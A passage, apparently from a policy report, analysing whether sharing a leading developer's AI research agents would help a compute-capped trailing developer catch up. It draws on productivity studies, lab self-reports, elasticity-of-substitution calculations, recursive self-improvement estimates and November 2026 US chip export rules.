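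This result is tentative. It comes from only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have favoured their own way of answering the question. Mild bias would not explain the scores, though, because the graders complained about basic errors, such as drawing a general conclusion from a few failed attempts. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

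A project at Anthropic had very different results. Agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Scores ran from zero, the weak model's performance alone, to 100 per cent, the performance of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers scored 23 per cent after about a week. The agents scored 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. These agents could also test each idea against the score, whereas the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had to judge for themselves whether a result was worth anything.

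Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement directly. It collected 129 moments from its researchers' work with Claude when the researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, decided whether the model or the human had the better idea. The best model in November 2025 won 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026. The choice of moments favoured the models, since the human had always gone wrong. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. A researcher doesn't know which kind of moment she is in, so she can't take the model's advice every time they disagree. Still, the rise in the models' win rate suggests that their judgement is improving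 too.

How much this weakness matters depends on how AI research advances. Anthropic argues that great ideas are rare and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. On that view, agents can already do much of the work that advances the frontier. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much of frontier development is answering open-ended questions and how much is improving a known score. Pretraining and post-training have many known scores to improve, which favours Anthropic's view, but a team still has to decide which scores to trust and which gains from small-scale experiments are likely to hold in a large model.

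The hypothetical recipient would not hand whole projects to agents. Its 500 researchers can supply the judgement the agents lacked, for example by dropping a weak line of work on the first day or telling the agent to use real data. Premise 1 requires only that these researchers get more done with an agent than without one. The failed papers do suggest that the researchers would remain the bottleneck, as in the worked example, where the gain could never exceed 1.67 because 30 hours of work a week still required a human.

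### What the laboratories report about themselves

The largest claims come from AI companies, which have the strongest models and the most practice in using them. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer added eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the real gain. In the GitHub results, a 17-fold rise in lines went with a 30 per cent rise in releases, which suggests how large the overstatement might be.

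In March 2026 Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. By Amdahl's law, a fourfold gain on the same mix of work requires AI to speed up tasks that used to fill at least three quarters of a person's time, which would have to include a good deal of planning and analysis as well as coding. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower, citing METR's finding that developers overestimate how much AI speeds them up. In METR's first experiment, developers believed AI made them 1.25 times as fast, but they worked at 0.84 times their usual speed, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. The same error at Anthropic would mean the true figure was about 2.7, although nobody knows whether different people using much better tools make the same error.

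Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic launched a prototype R&D Automation Index in September 2026. The index, the company's newest measure, uses internal records such as Slack messages instead of asking people how fast they feel they work. It rates the company's AI research work on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says that Claude "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, 26 per cent of the work was at AL4, up from under 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

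The index measures who does the work, not how quickly, so converting it to a speed takes some guesswork. Suppose that the percentages are shares of the time people would once have needed, that work at AL4 takes them no time, and that the 64 per cent at AL3 goes 1.5 times faster. The work as a whole then goes about 1.9 times faster, or 1.35 times faster if there is no gain at AL3. The first figure is generous because supervision takes time, and both leave out any steps between finishing the work and improving a model.

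In July 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. A recipient under a cap on large training runs could use an agent for this kind of work. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that GPT-5.6 Sol's 81-page system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities and risks, does not mention the episode, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the work the model did.

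None of this has yet clearly sped up improvement in the models themselves. By June, Anthropic had still seen no sustained doubling of its own pace. One reason, its engineers found, was that people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it. The engineers also had far more new ideas and tools than they could pursue. IFP notes that Anthropic's benchmarking puts its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speedup across the field as of August 2026.

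Epoch AI's result is weak evidence against a small gain. Developers did the research behind the models released in August months earlier, with older agents, and progress might have slowed without AI if improvements were getting harder to find. Benchmark scores also jump with each new model, which would make a 20 per cent speedup hard to see. That speedup is smaller than the best estimate for the software company, but over two years it would still give the hypothetical recipient nearly five extra months of research at its old pace.

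## Whether the same tool helps weaker teams more

Premise 2 is that the recipient's research speeds up at least as much as the provider's. One reason to believe it is that AI tools helped the weakest workers most in several workplace experiments. If the same were true of AI developers, a follower would gain more than the leader from the same model.

Levelling means a tool narrows the ratio between the output of the stronger and weaker workers or teams that use it. Suppose a weak programmer finishes 10 tasks a month and a strong one finishes 40. A tool raises the weak programmer's output by 30 per cent, to 13, and the strong one's by 15 per cent, to 46. The strong programmer then produces about 3.5 times as much instead of 4 times, which is levelling, even though the difference between them grows from 30 tasks to 33. The ratio is the right measure here because the gap between the recipient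 and the leader depends on the recipient's speed divided by the leader's.

The claim that followers gain more from AI could mean that less skilled individuals gain more than skilled ones, that trailing organisations gain more than leading ones, or that AI helps more with copying a known result than with finding a new one. Most of the evidence is about individuals and does not automatically apply to organisations.

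### Why gains for individuals need not add up

In two hypothetical teams of 100 people each, junior staff write code and senior staff review it. An agent makes every junior 30 per cent faster and does nothing for the seniors, so among individuals it strongly favours the less experienced. The leading team has 60 juniors and 40 seniors, and the seniors have time to spare, so the team finishes 30 per cent more work. The trailing team has 90 juniors and 10 seniors, who already spend every hour reviewing. Its juniors write 30 per cent more code, but the extra code waits for review and the team finishes no more than before.

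A trailing organisation may have good people and be behind because it started late, has fewer chips or bet on the wrong design. In that case, we can't infer anything about it from evidence that tools help weak programmers.

Organisations also differ in how much they use the same tool. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) reports on a study of more than 7,000 office workers who had an AI assistant built into their software. The average worker used it in 41 per cent of weeks, but the average for individual firms ranged from 6.3 to 75 per cent. Management accounts for some of this difference. Feng and Yun (2026) found that company policy constrains software engineers' control over their work more than the engineers' own preferences do.

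### Evidence that weaker workers gain more

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) is the best-known study of whether AI helps weaker workers more. It followed 5,172 technical-support chat agents for a large American software company, most of them from the Philippines. Between late 2020 and early 2021, the company gave some of them a tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested replies as the customer typed. Training places were limited, so people in the same team got the tool at different times, and the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting.

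The tool raised the number of problems workers solved per hour by 15 per cent on average, and by 30 per cent for less skilled and less experienced workers. Workers with two months' experience and the tool did as well as those with more than six months' experience and no tool. The best workers hardly gained, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

The tool's developer had trained it on the company's past chats, giving more weight to those of the top performers. Less skilled workers who used it began to write more like skilled ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tool spread the best workers' practices. The gains were largest for moderately rare problems, which workers seldom saw but which still appeared often enough in the training data. The tool made no suggestions on topics with too little data. By analogy, a provider's model should help a recipient most with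 methods that appear in papers and public code but that the recipient's engineers have never used, and least with problems nobody has solved.

This setting also has no review queue like the one that held back the trailing team in the example. The support staff worked alone, and the quality of one person's work did not directly affect anyone else's, so individual gains added up.

The largest experiments on programmers point the same way, but less clearly. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed manufacturer. In each trial, developers were randomly assigned either to get access to GitHub Copilot, then an autocomplete tool, or to wait for it. Developers who used it completed 26 per cent more pull requests, with a margin of error from about 6 to 46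 per cent.

Only Microsoft supplied data on experience. Developers who had joined more recently than the median raised their output by 27 to 39 per cent, depending on the measure, while those who had been there longer raised theirs by 8 to 13 per cent. Junior staff gained 21 to 40 per cent and senior staff 7 to 16 per cent. The pattern is consistent, but the data are so noisy that none of these differences between groups is statistically significant. The differences are significant when Cui and colleagues count everyone who was offered the tool, including people who didn't use it. But newer staff were more likely to take it up and keep using it, so part of that result reflects willingness to use the tool rather than how much it helped.

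More recent tools also seem to have some levelling effect. Demirer and colleagues, whose GitHub data extend to agents, found larger effects for less active developers, though the most active also gained a good deal. But less active developers are not necessarily weaker, and someone who saves two changes a week can double that much more easily than someone who saves fifty.

A tool can also narrow the gap between weaker and stronger workers by getting in the way of the best ones. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, found that AI help made replies faster without solving more problems, and that it disrupted the work of top performers. Good engineers at an AI developer would soon stop using a tool that slowed them down.

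### Evidence that experienced workers gain more

Other studies have found larger gains for more experienced workers. In *Who Is Using AI to Code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to detect AI-written Python functions in more than 30 million commits (submitted code changes) on GitHub from 2019 to 2024. By the end of 2024, AI wrote about 29 per cent of Python functions in the United States. They compared each American developer's output in quarters of heavier and lighter AI use. A rise from no AI use to 29 per cent was associated with 3.6 per cent more commits. The increase came entirely from experienced developers, who made 6.2 per cent more commits. Early-career developers showed no significant gain, even though the newest used AI for 37 per cent of their code, compared with 27 per cent for the most experienced.

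Daniotti and colleagues suggest that experienced developers understand AI-written code and spot its mistakes more quickly. Their estimates are probably too low because the classifier makes errors, and commit counts are a poor measure of quality. They also measure experience differently from Cui and colleagues. A Microsoft developer with a short tenure may have spent ten years at other companies, while Daniotti and colleagues measure experience by how long someone has been active on GitHub. Both findings could therefore be right, since new arrivals may gain from help with an unfamiliar codebase, and general programming skill may help people judge what the AI produces.

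*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, suggests that gains concentrate among inexperienced developers and in new projects. This would fit METR's 2025 trial, in which experienced programmers were slower with AI on projects they knew very well. A leading AI developer has a large training system that its senior engineers know very well. A follower that is still building its own may have more new code to write, and so may gain more from the same tool.

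Agents may favour experience more than autocomplete did. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied organisations that used Cursor, comparing 24 that had access to its agent with 8 that did not. According to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, a newsletter summary of the study, the number of code changes that organisations merged each week rose by 39 per cent after the agent became the default. Developers with 6.6 more years of experience accepted the agent's code 6 per cent more often, whereas with autocomplete, less experienced developers accepted more. Cursor, which sells the product, adds that experienced developers wrote more plans before coding. Their higher acceptance rate suggests that they gave the agent better instructions, but it doesn't show that they gained more from it. Similarly, Feng and Yun found that experienced developers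 kept control by delegating in detail, while novices swung between relying on AI too much and avoiding it.

Whether weaker teams gain more probably depends more on the type of task than on the tool. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) concludes that less skilled people gain most on well-defined tasks, and that skilled people tend to gain more as tasks become complex and open-ended. Customer service is mostly well-defined, because it is clear whether the customer's problem has been fixed. Running a business is open-ended, and Cui and colleagues cite a study of entrepreneurs in which the most productive gained most from AI. AI research includes both well-defined and open-ended tasks.

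Some of the skill can be learned quickly. In an education experiment, *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) found that how much people gained depended on their competence in working with AI, but that light training reduced the differences without lowering the average. A follower could give its engineers such training in a few days, though teaching them which experiments are worth running would take much longer.

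Evidence on scientists is thinner. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) argues, without measuring the effect, that AI tools may give researchers at poorer institutions abilities that only elite laboratories used to have. It also points out that private companies now hold the data, computing power and talent for leading AI research, which better tools for outsiders would not change. The evidence on programmers has a different limitation. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) notes that almost all studies follow individuals using a single assistant, and few look at one person directing a team of agents, which is how a recipient would want to use the provider's model.

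### Catching up and leading

A follower may gain more from the same tool than the leader, even if its engineers are equally good, because it does different work. Suppose the leader spends ten weeks improving a training recipe, six of them choosing ideas, interpreting results and dropping what failed, and four writing and running code. The follower has read that the method works, so it skips most of the search. It spends two weeks understanding the method and four building it.

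If both teams use an agent that makes coding five times faster, each team's four weeks of coding shrink to 0.8. The leader finishes in 6.8 weeks instead of ten, 1.47 times as fast. The follower finishes in 2.8 weeks instead of six, 2.14 times as fast. The follower gains more because coding makes up two thirds of its work and only 40 per cent of the leader's.

Knowing that a problem has a solution also makes an agent less likely to drop a good idea too soon, as the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did. A follower reproducing a published method knows that a poor result probably means a bug, and can tell the agent to keep looking for it. The follower often also has a target score, such as the leader's published benchmark result.

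A follower may also be short of engineers rather than ideas. Published papers contain more promising methods than most teams have time to try, and agents let teams try more of them. If the follower's researchers are worse at choosing among methods, the model may help with that too. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI models predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

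These advantages shrink as the follower catches up. It cannot copy results faster than other developers publish them, and results the leader keeps secret are harder to copy. Once the follower has copied the published results, it has to search for improvements like everyone else, and coding becomes a smaller part of its work. Agents could therefore bring a follower close to the leader quickly without giving it any special advantage in overtaking the leader.

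A follower that relies on coding agents to rebuild the leader's methods quickly might also struggle to improve on them. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had people complete a programming task with or without a coding agent, then tested their understanding and asked them to extend the code without one. The agents helped with the first task, but people who had used them understood their code less well and were no better prepared to extend it. Those who pasted in prompts or accepted edits automatically tended to understand least.

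Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the reverse in customer service, where workers kept part of their gains during outages of the tool. The difference may be that support workers read and sent each suggestion themselves, while a coding agent can do a whole task without its user following the details. If AI research is more like the programming task, a recipient would come to depend on the provider's model, and the provider's right to withdraw access would matter more.

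### What the leader has that the recipient does not

Agents repeat their users' bad decisions as readily as good ones, so a team with better judgement wastes fewer experiments. The leading team usually has more people who have trained very large models and know what goes wrong. Chan and colleagues note that engineers use rules of thumb to monitor large training runs and intervene during them, and that there is little evidence so far on how well AI can help with this.

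The leader also has internal tools and private data. The customer service tool worked well because its developer had trained it on the company's own chats. A leading AI developer could likewise tune a model on its researchers' code, experiment logs and failures, and keep that version for itself while the recipient gets the general model. If the offer allowed it, the recipient could have the provider tune the general model on the recipient's records, but a trailing developer's records contain fewer of the answers it needs.

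Finally, the leader can use each new model before it releases it. This head start seems to favour the leader, but its effect depends on how long it is compared with the gap. Let u(t) be the speed a developer can reach with the newest model inside the provider at month t, and suppose the provider's staff have each model h months before the recipient does. If the same model gives both sides the same speed, the recipient works at u(t − h), and the earlier formula for the gap becomes

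G′(t) = 1 − u(t − h) / u(t − G)

While models are improving, the gap shrinks if the head start is shorter than the gap, because the recipient then has a better model than the leader had at the same point. The gap stays the same if the two are equal and grows only if the head start is longer.

Suppose that the leader now works at 1.44 times its speed before AI, and that each month's newer models add 0.02. It worked at 1.32 six months ago and 1.20 twelve months ago. At the start of access, the gap would change by these amounts each month:

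| Provider's head start | Gap of 6 months | Gap of 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.09 | −0.20 |
| 3 months | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| 6 months | 0 | −0.10 |
| 12 months | +0.09 | 0 |

The numbers are invented, but the result holds for any steady improvement in models. A three-month head start gives very little protection to a leader that is twelve months ahead. The leader could still keep its lead if it gained more from each model than the recipient did. With a three-month head start, the recipient works with models that would make the leader 38 per cent faster than without AI. A six-month gap would hold steady if the recipient gained only 32 per cent from those models, or 84 per cent of the leader's benefit, and a twelve-month gap would hold steady if it gained only 20 per cent, or about half.

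Slow adoption lengthens the head start. Microsoft, which owns Copilot, began its trial in September 2022, ten months before Accenture and about a year before the manufacturer, although Copilot had been on public sale since June 2022. Even at Microsoft, only 8.5 per cent of the developers who were offered the tool signed up in the first two weeks, and most of the early growth came after two reminder emails the following February. Programmers now adopt such tools much faster, so a recipient's AI researchers would probably lose weeks rather than months to slow adoption.

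### Two recipients

A state with twenty machine-learning engineers and 500 AI chips, tiny by the standards of frontier development, lacks almost everything an agent can supply. Without the agent, its engineers would spend months learning methods that other countries published years ago, and much of their work would be copying. If the provider's agent tripled their output, they could adapt an open-weight model to the national language, build better tests for it, and do several such projects at once.

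None of this would threaten the leader. The state's 500 chips would need about 16 years to complete a training run at the agreement's cap. If the state rented or bought more chips, the agent would matter more, since a shortage of engineers would hold the state back less. But twenty people who had never overseen a large run would still have trouble telling whether the agent was handling one properly.

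The studies of levelling give little reason to expect an unusually large gain for a firm that has a thousand engineers and a large cluster and trails the leader by six months. Its engineers are not novices, it has already reproduced most of what others have published, and much of its remaining work is the same kind of search that the leader does. It probably uses good agents already, so the provider's model might add only 10 per cent to its output. That would still equal the work of a hundred more engineers, whereas tripling the state's output would add the work of forty.

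With a three-month head start and the speeds assumed above, the leader would lose about half a month of its six-month lead in the first year. If the firm got noticeably less from each model than the leader did, the leader would lose none of its lead.

The recipient in the original offer is twelve months behind and could gain more ground than either. It has the chips to test what its agents build, and it has more published methods left to copy than the firm does. On the same assumptions, it would cut its gap by about a month and a half in the first year, before counting any extra gain from copying.

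## Why scarce compute limits the gain

An agent may write fifty experiments overnight, but the recipient has to run them on its own chips, because hosted access doesn't include compute for running experiments. Premise 3 is that the recipient still gains despite this shortage.

Chips per researcher matter more here than total chips. The hypothetical recipient has 50,000 chips and 500 researchers, or 100 chips per researcher. If the provider's leading company has 200,000 chips and 1,000 researchers, or 200 chips per researcher, the recipient is short of compute by comparison, even though 50,000 chips is a large cluster.

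Most of these chips run experiments rather than final training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The rest went on training that did not directly produce the weights of a public product. The paper cites similar proportions for Chinese developers.

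### Labour and compute in one formula

Labour can partly replace compute. A team with few chips can choose its experiments more carefully, or try ideas on small models first. But a promising idea eventually needs a large test, and more thinking does not replace that test.

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = (a K^r + (1 − a) L^r)^(1/r)

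Y is research output, K is the compute available for experiments, and L is research labour, including the work of agents. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r). If salaries rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a developer that wants the same output as cheaply as possible uses 2 per cent more compute per researcher when the elasticity is 2, and 0.5 per cent more when it is 0.5. Economists call the inputs substitutes when the elasticity is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When it is 0, they work only in fixed proportions.

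Doubling both inputs doubles output, so only their proportions matter. Suppose the leader has K = 1 and L = 1, and the recipient has half as many chips per researcher, so K = 0.5 and L = 1. Suppose also that a is 0.5 and that agents triple effective labour on both sides, raising L from 1 to 3.

At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and the formula becomes Y = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L). The leader's output rises from 1 to 1.5, while the recipient's rises from 0.67 to 0.86, a factor of 1.29. Even unlimited labour could only double the leader's output and raise the recipient's by half, because the supply of chips would still limit experiments.

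At an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5 and the formula becomes Y = (0.5√K + 0.5√L)². The leader's output rises by a factor of 1.87. The recipient's rises from 0.73 to 1.49, a factor of 2.04. The recipient now gains more than the leader because a team with few chips already relies more on labour, which the agents multiply.

| Elasticity | Gain with full compute | Gain with half the compute |
|---|---|---|
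| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.29 |
| 0.61 | 1.58 | 1.41 |
| 0.83 | 1.68 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 1.87 | 2.04 |
| 2.58 | 1.90 | 2.11 |

So the elasticity determines whether a compute-poor recipient gains less than the leader or more. Suppose that both sides get the agents on the first day of the agreement and that progress rises in step with research output. After two years, the twelve-month gap would shrink to about 11.4 months if the elasticity were 0.5, and to 4.2 months if it were 2. If only the leader had the agents, the gap would grow to about 16 months at an elasticity of 0.5 and 17.6 months at 2. By sharing the agents, the provider would nearly keep its twelve-month lead, as it aims to, at the lower elasticity, but would lose about two thirds of it at the higher one.

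### What the estimates are worth

Nobody has measured the elasticity well. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made what they call a first empirical estimate for leading AI developers. They used 27 observations, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek in the years each was active between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period. The more developers responded by increasing compute per employee, the easier it must be to substitute compute for labor, so the size of the response gives the elasticity. Their estimate was 2.58, which is the last row of the table, where the compute-poor recipient gains most.

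They then redefined compute as the number of experiments near the size of its best model that a company can afford, since research on enormous models may require enormous experiments. By this measure compute became more expensive, because models grew faster than chip prices fell. The estimated elasticity dropped to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that agents add nothing unless the developer can also run more large experiments.

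Both figures come from the same 27 observations, so the choice of definition moves the estimate from one end of the table to the other. Whitfill and Wu give one reason to doubt the higher figure. If raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely.

The lower figure has a worse problem. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, although they wanted to see how developers adjust that number. They concede that the estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason. The one-third ratio is also in doubt. The estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for OpenAI in 2024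 gives experiments nine times as much compute as final training, though the two sources may draw the line between research and training differently.

Other inputs are rough too. The staff numbers include people who do no research, and many of the salaries come from job advertisements and salary websites. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the higher estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. That is below 1, where the compute-poor recipient gains slightly less than the leader, though they describe the result as qualitatively similar. They also assumed that AI did none of the research in these years, so their data cannot be used to measure how well compute and the labour of agents substitute for each other.

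Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the problems go beyond this one number. They tried to measure how much better AI software gets when research effort doubles. One of their measures of effort was the number of published papers on language, but this misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which language models use but which researchers developed largely for computer vision. Counting only the staff and compute of AI companies misses what those companies learn from universities. The data on software quality are no better, since they give only an average rate of improvement over several years.

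Ho and Whitfill also estimate that compute takes roughly 59 to 75 per cent of developers' research spending, and they use two thirds. If developers spend their money sensibly, this share measures how much output responds to compute, so a in the formula would be about two thirds, not a half. At an elasticity of 1, tripling labour then raises output by the cube root of 3, or 1.44 times, for rich and poor developers alike. A recipient that wanted to work 1.2 times faster would need 1.73 times as much effective labour. The elasticity of 1 is a convenient baseline, and Ho and Whitfill did not measure it. At 0.5, with the same weight of two thirds, tripling labour would raise the leader's output 1.29 times and the recipient's 1.15 times.

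Some writers think the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is a little below 1. Davidson's blog post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers an elasticity of about 0.83 (r = −0.2). Unlimited AI labour would then speed up software progress at most about 30-fold, because compute would limit further gains. Agents that triple effective labour are nowhere near that limit, and at this elasticity the recipient's gain of 1.62 is almost as large as the leader's 1.68. So if compute and labour are only weak complements, the recipient's shortage of chips does little to preserve the leader's advantage for now.

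More recent work has not settled the question. Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings "inconclusive" and offer no replacement. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, but borrows the figure from an Epoch AI model of the whole economy. The figure also measures something different, because compute in Tadepalli's model includes the chips that run automated researchers but not the chips they need for experiments.

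The ratio of compute to researchers has changed enormously since 2014, which is one argument against a very low elasticity of substitution between raw compute and researchers. If the two had to be used in nearly fixed proportions, one of them should have become a hard limit along the way. The argument is weaker for large experiments, because models grew along with the clusters.

Better evidence would have to come from experiments. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method: asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But few managers could judge this by feel precisely enough to distinguish a low elasticity from a high one. With a at 0.5, the formula implies that doubling the researchers alone multiplies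 the leader's output by 1.33 at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 1.46 at an elasticity of 2.

### Whether the leader can run away

In recursive self-improvement, AI models help build their own successors. If this loop became strong enough, the leader's progress would accelerate even with a fixed number of chips and people. A follower's shortage of compute would then matter much less than how far it was behind the leader's best model.

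Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop would have to be for the acceleration to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Multiplying training compute by about 2.7 has added about 6.5 points to this index. They assume that better algorithms work just as well as more compute, and that algorithms improve in proportion to research effort. Under these assumptions, the acceleration sustains itself only if each extra point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

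Cunningham and colleagues put the actual figure at about 9 per cent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its coding agent in February 2025. At that time the evidence did not clearly show that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain, which is 9 per cent a point compounded over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated. If the true gain was about 2.7-fold, as METR's finding on self-reports suggested, the figure is 6 per cent.

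The calculation is rough, and its authors believe the return is rising, but it suggests that in 2026 the leader still needed more chips to keep speeding up. Agents do not yet seem to remove that need, even in a task that suits them. METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model whose training code volunteers compete to improve. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent improvement, and their returns fell much more slowly. A recipient using the provider's agents this way might find the easy improvements in weeks and then little more.

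### Cheaper experiments

The main counterargument is that the amount of useful compute is not fixed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) points out that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. If agents find more of these improvements, the same chips can run more and more experiments, and the recipient's K grows along with its L.

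Agents have already found ways to save compute. Whitfill and Wu cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that cut the training time of the company's language models by 1 per cent. On the recipient's cluster, a saving of that size would be equivalent to about 500 chips. Agents can also save compute by catching a bug before a run starts, or by stopping a run that fails overnight instead of leaving it until someone arrives at work.

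Whitfill and Wu's second definition of compute leads to the objection that better algorithms don't normally let a developer run more near-frontier experiments. The developer normally uses an improvement in its largest model as well as in its experiments, so each experiment does more but has to resemble a more powerful model. On this view, reducing the compute each experiment needs helps only a developer whose largest model has stopped growing.

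The cap in the hypothetical agreement would stop the recipient's model growing in this way. A test at 1 per cent of the cap takes 14 hours on all 50,000 chips, so the recipient could run about 630 a year if the chips did nothing else. If the leader trains models ten times as large on its 200,000 chips, a test at 1 per cent of that size takes about 35 hours, so the leader could run about 250 a year. By this measure the recipient has more compute for experiments than the leader, and five times as much per researcher. A cap that slows the recipient's largest models therefore also reduces the compute it needs for tests at a given fraction of their size.

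How much this helps depends on whether lessons from small models carry over to large ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite research finding that pretraining algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some recent advances may therefore work only at a scale the cap forbids. But developers may have found improvements for large models mainly because that is what they were looking for. Academic groups, which have few chips, tend to look for methods that suit small runs, and a capped recipient with good agents would have the same incentive.

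Some parts of training also have little room for efficiency gains. If a piece of code already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its potential, agents can at most double its speed. And by Amdahl's law, if agents can speed up only half of a run, the whole run can never become more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect progress to come in spurts, with agents quickly making the improvements they can and then stalling on the rest. In the longer term, the recipient could also use the provider's model to help design chips.

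### Chinese developers and the November 2026 rule

Chips also contribute to progress by making larger training runs possible. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) assumes that half of recent AI progress came from using more compute and half from better software. On that assumption, a recipient whose compute stopped growing would lose half its progress. If agents made its software research 1.29 times as fast, its total progress would still fall to about 64 per cent of the old pace. They would have to make it about twice as fast (2.04 times) to keep the old pace. A cap on the size of training runs would have a similar effect once the recipient reached it.

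A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is a partial test of this, because it reduces the compute available to Chinese developers that already have their own capable models. It requires licences for data centres outside the United States that provide large amounts of advanced American computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. At the speed assumed for the hypothetical recipient's chips, 750 of them would take about 39 days to finish the test that 50,000 finish in 14 hours, and more than ten years to finish a full run at the cap.

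Data centres that already provide such services have 90 days to get a licence. VOA, the American state broadcaster, reported that the department set the deadline at 17 February 2027 and will decide on licences case by case. The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some American companies.

Reuters' unnamed sources said that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters. One source partly blamed American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, and said the new rule could push the release from the end of the year into the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5.

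Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, depends more on rented chips abroad. It usually releases a major model every six months. According to a person who knows its operations, Moonshot expects that interval to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas compute, because capacity in China could not make up the difference. In that case, its next model, Kimi K4, might arrive around the middle of 2027. A second person said that safeguards against distillation had also slowed Moonshot's development, and that the company had begun to distil from Google's and Meta's models as well. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its current model, Kimi K3.

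The delay seen by late November is weak evidence about compute, because the rule probably did not cause it. Zhipu's release was due in the month the rule took effect, and existing suppliers could carry on until February. The evidence on compute consists of forecasts, and Moonshot's assumes a complete loss of access, although the department may grant some licences. Moonshot can already use its own models as coding agents, so its forecast implies that its staff do not expect agents to make up for the lost chips. But those chips are mainly for pretraining, which no amount of research labour can replace, so a shortage of them would not necessarily cancel the gain from agents in smaller experiments.

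Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects safeguards against distillation to have an effect sooner, because they interfere with post-training for interim releases, and limits on compute to matter more for the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that exposure to compute limits varies by company. Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres with Nvidia chips, while others combine Nvidia chips with domestic ones. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its processors. If those systems can sustain long training runs in 2027, the compute shortage will ease.

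### Compute to run the agents

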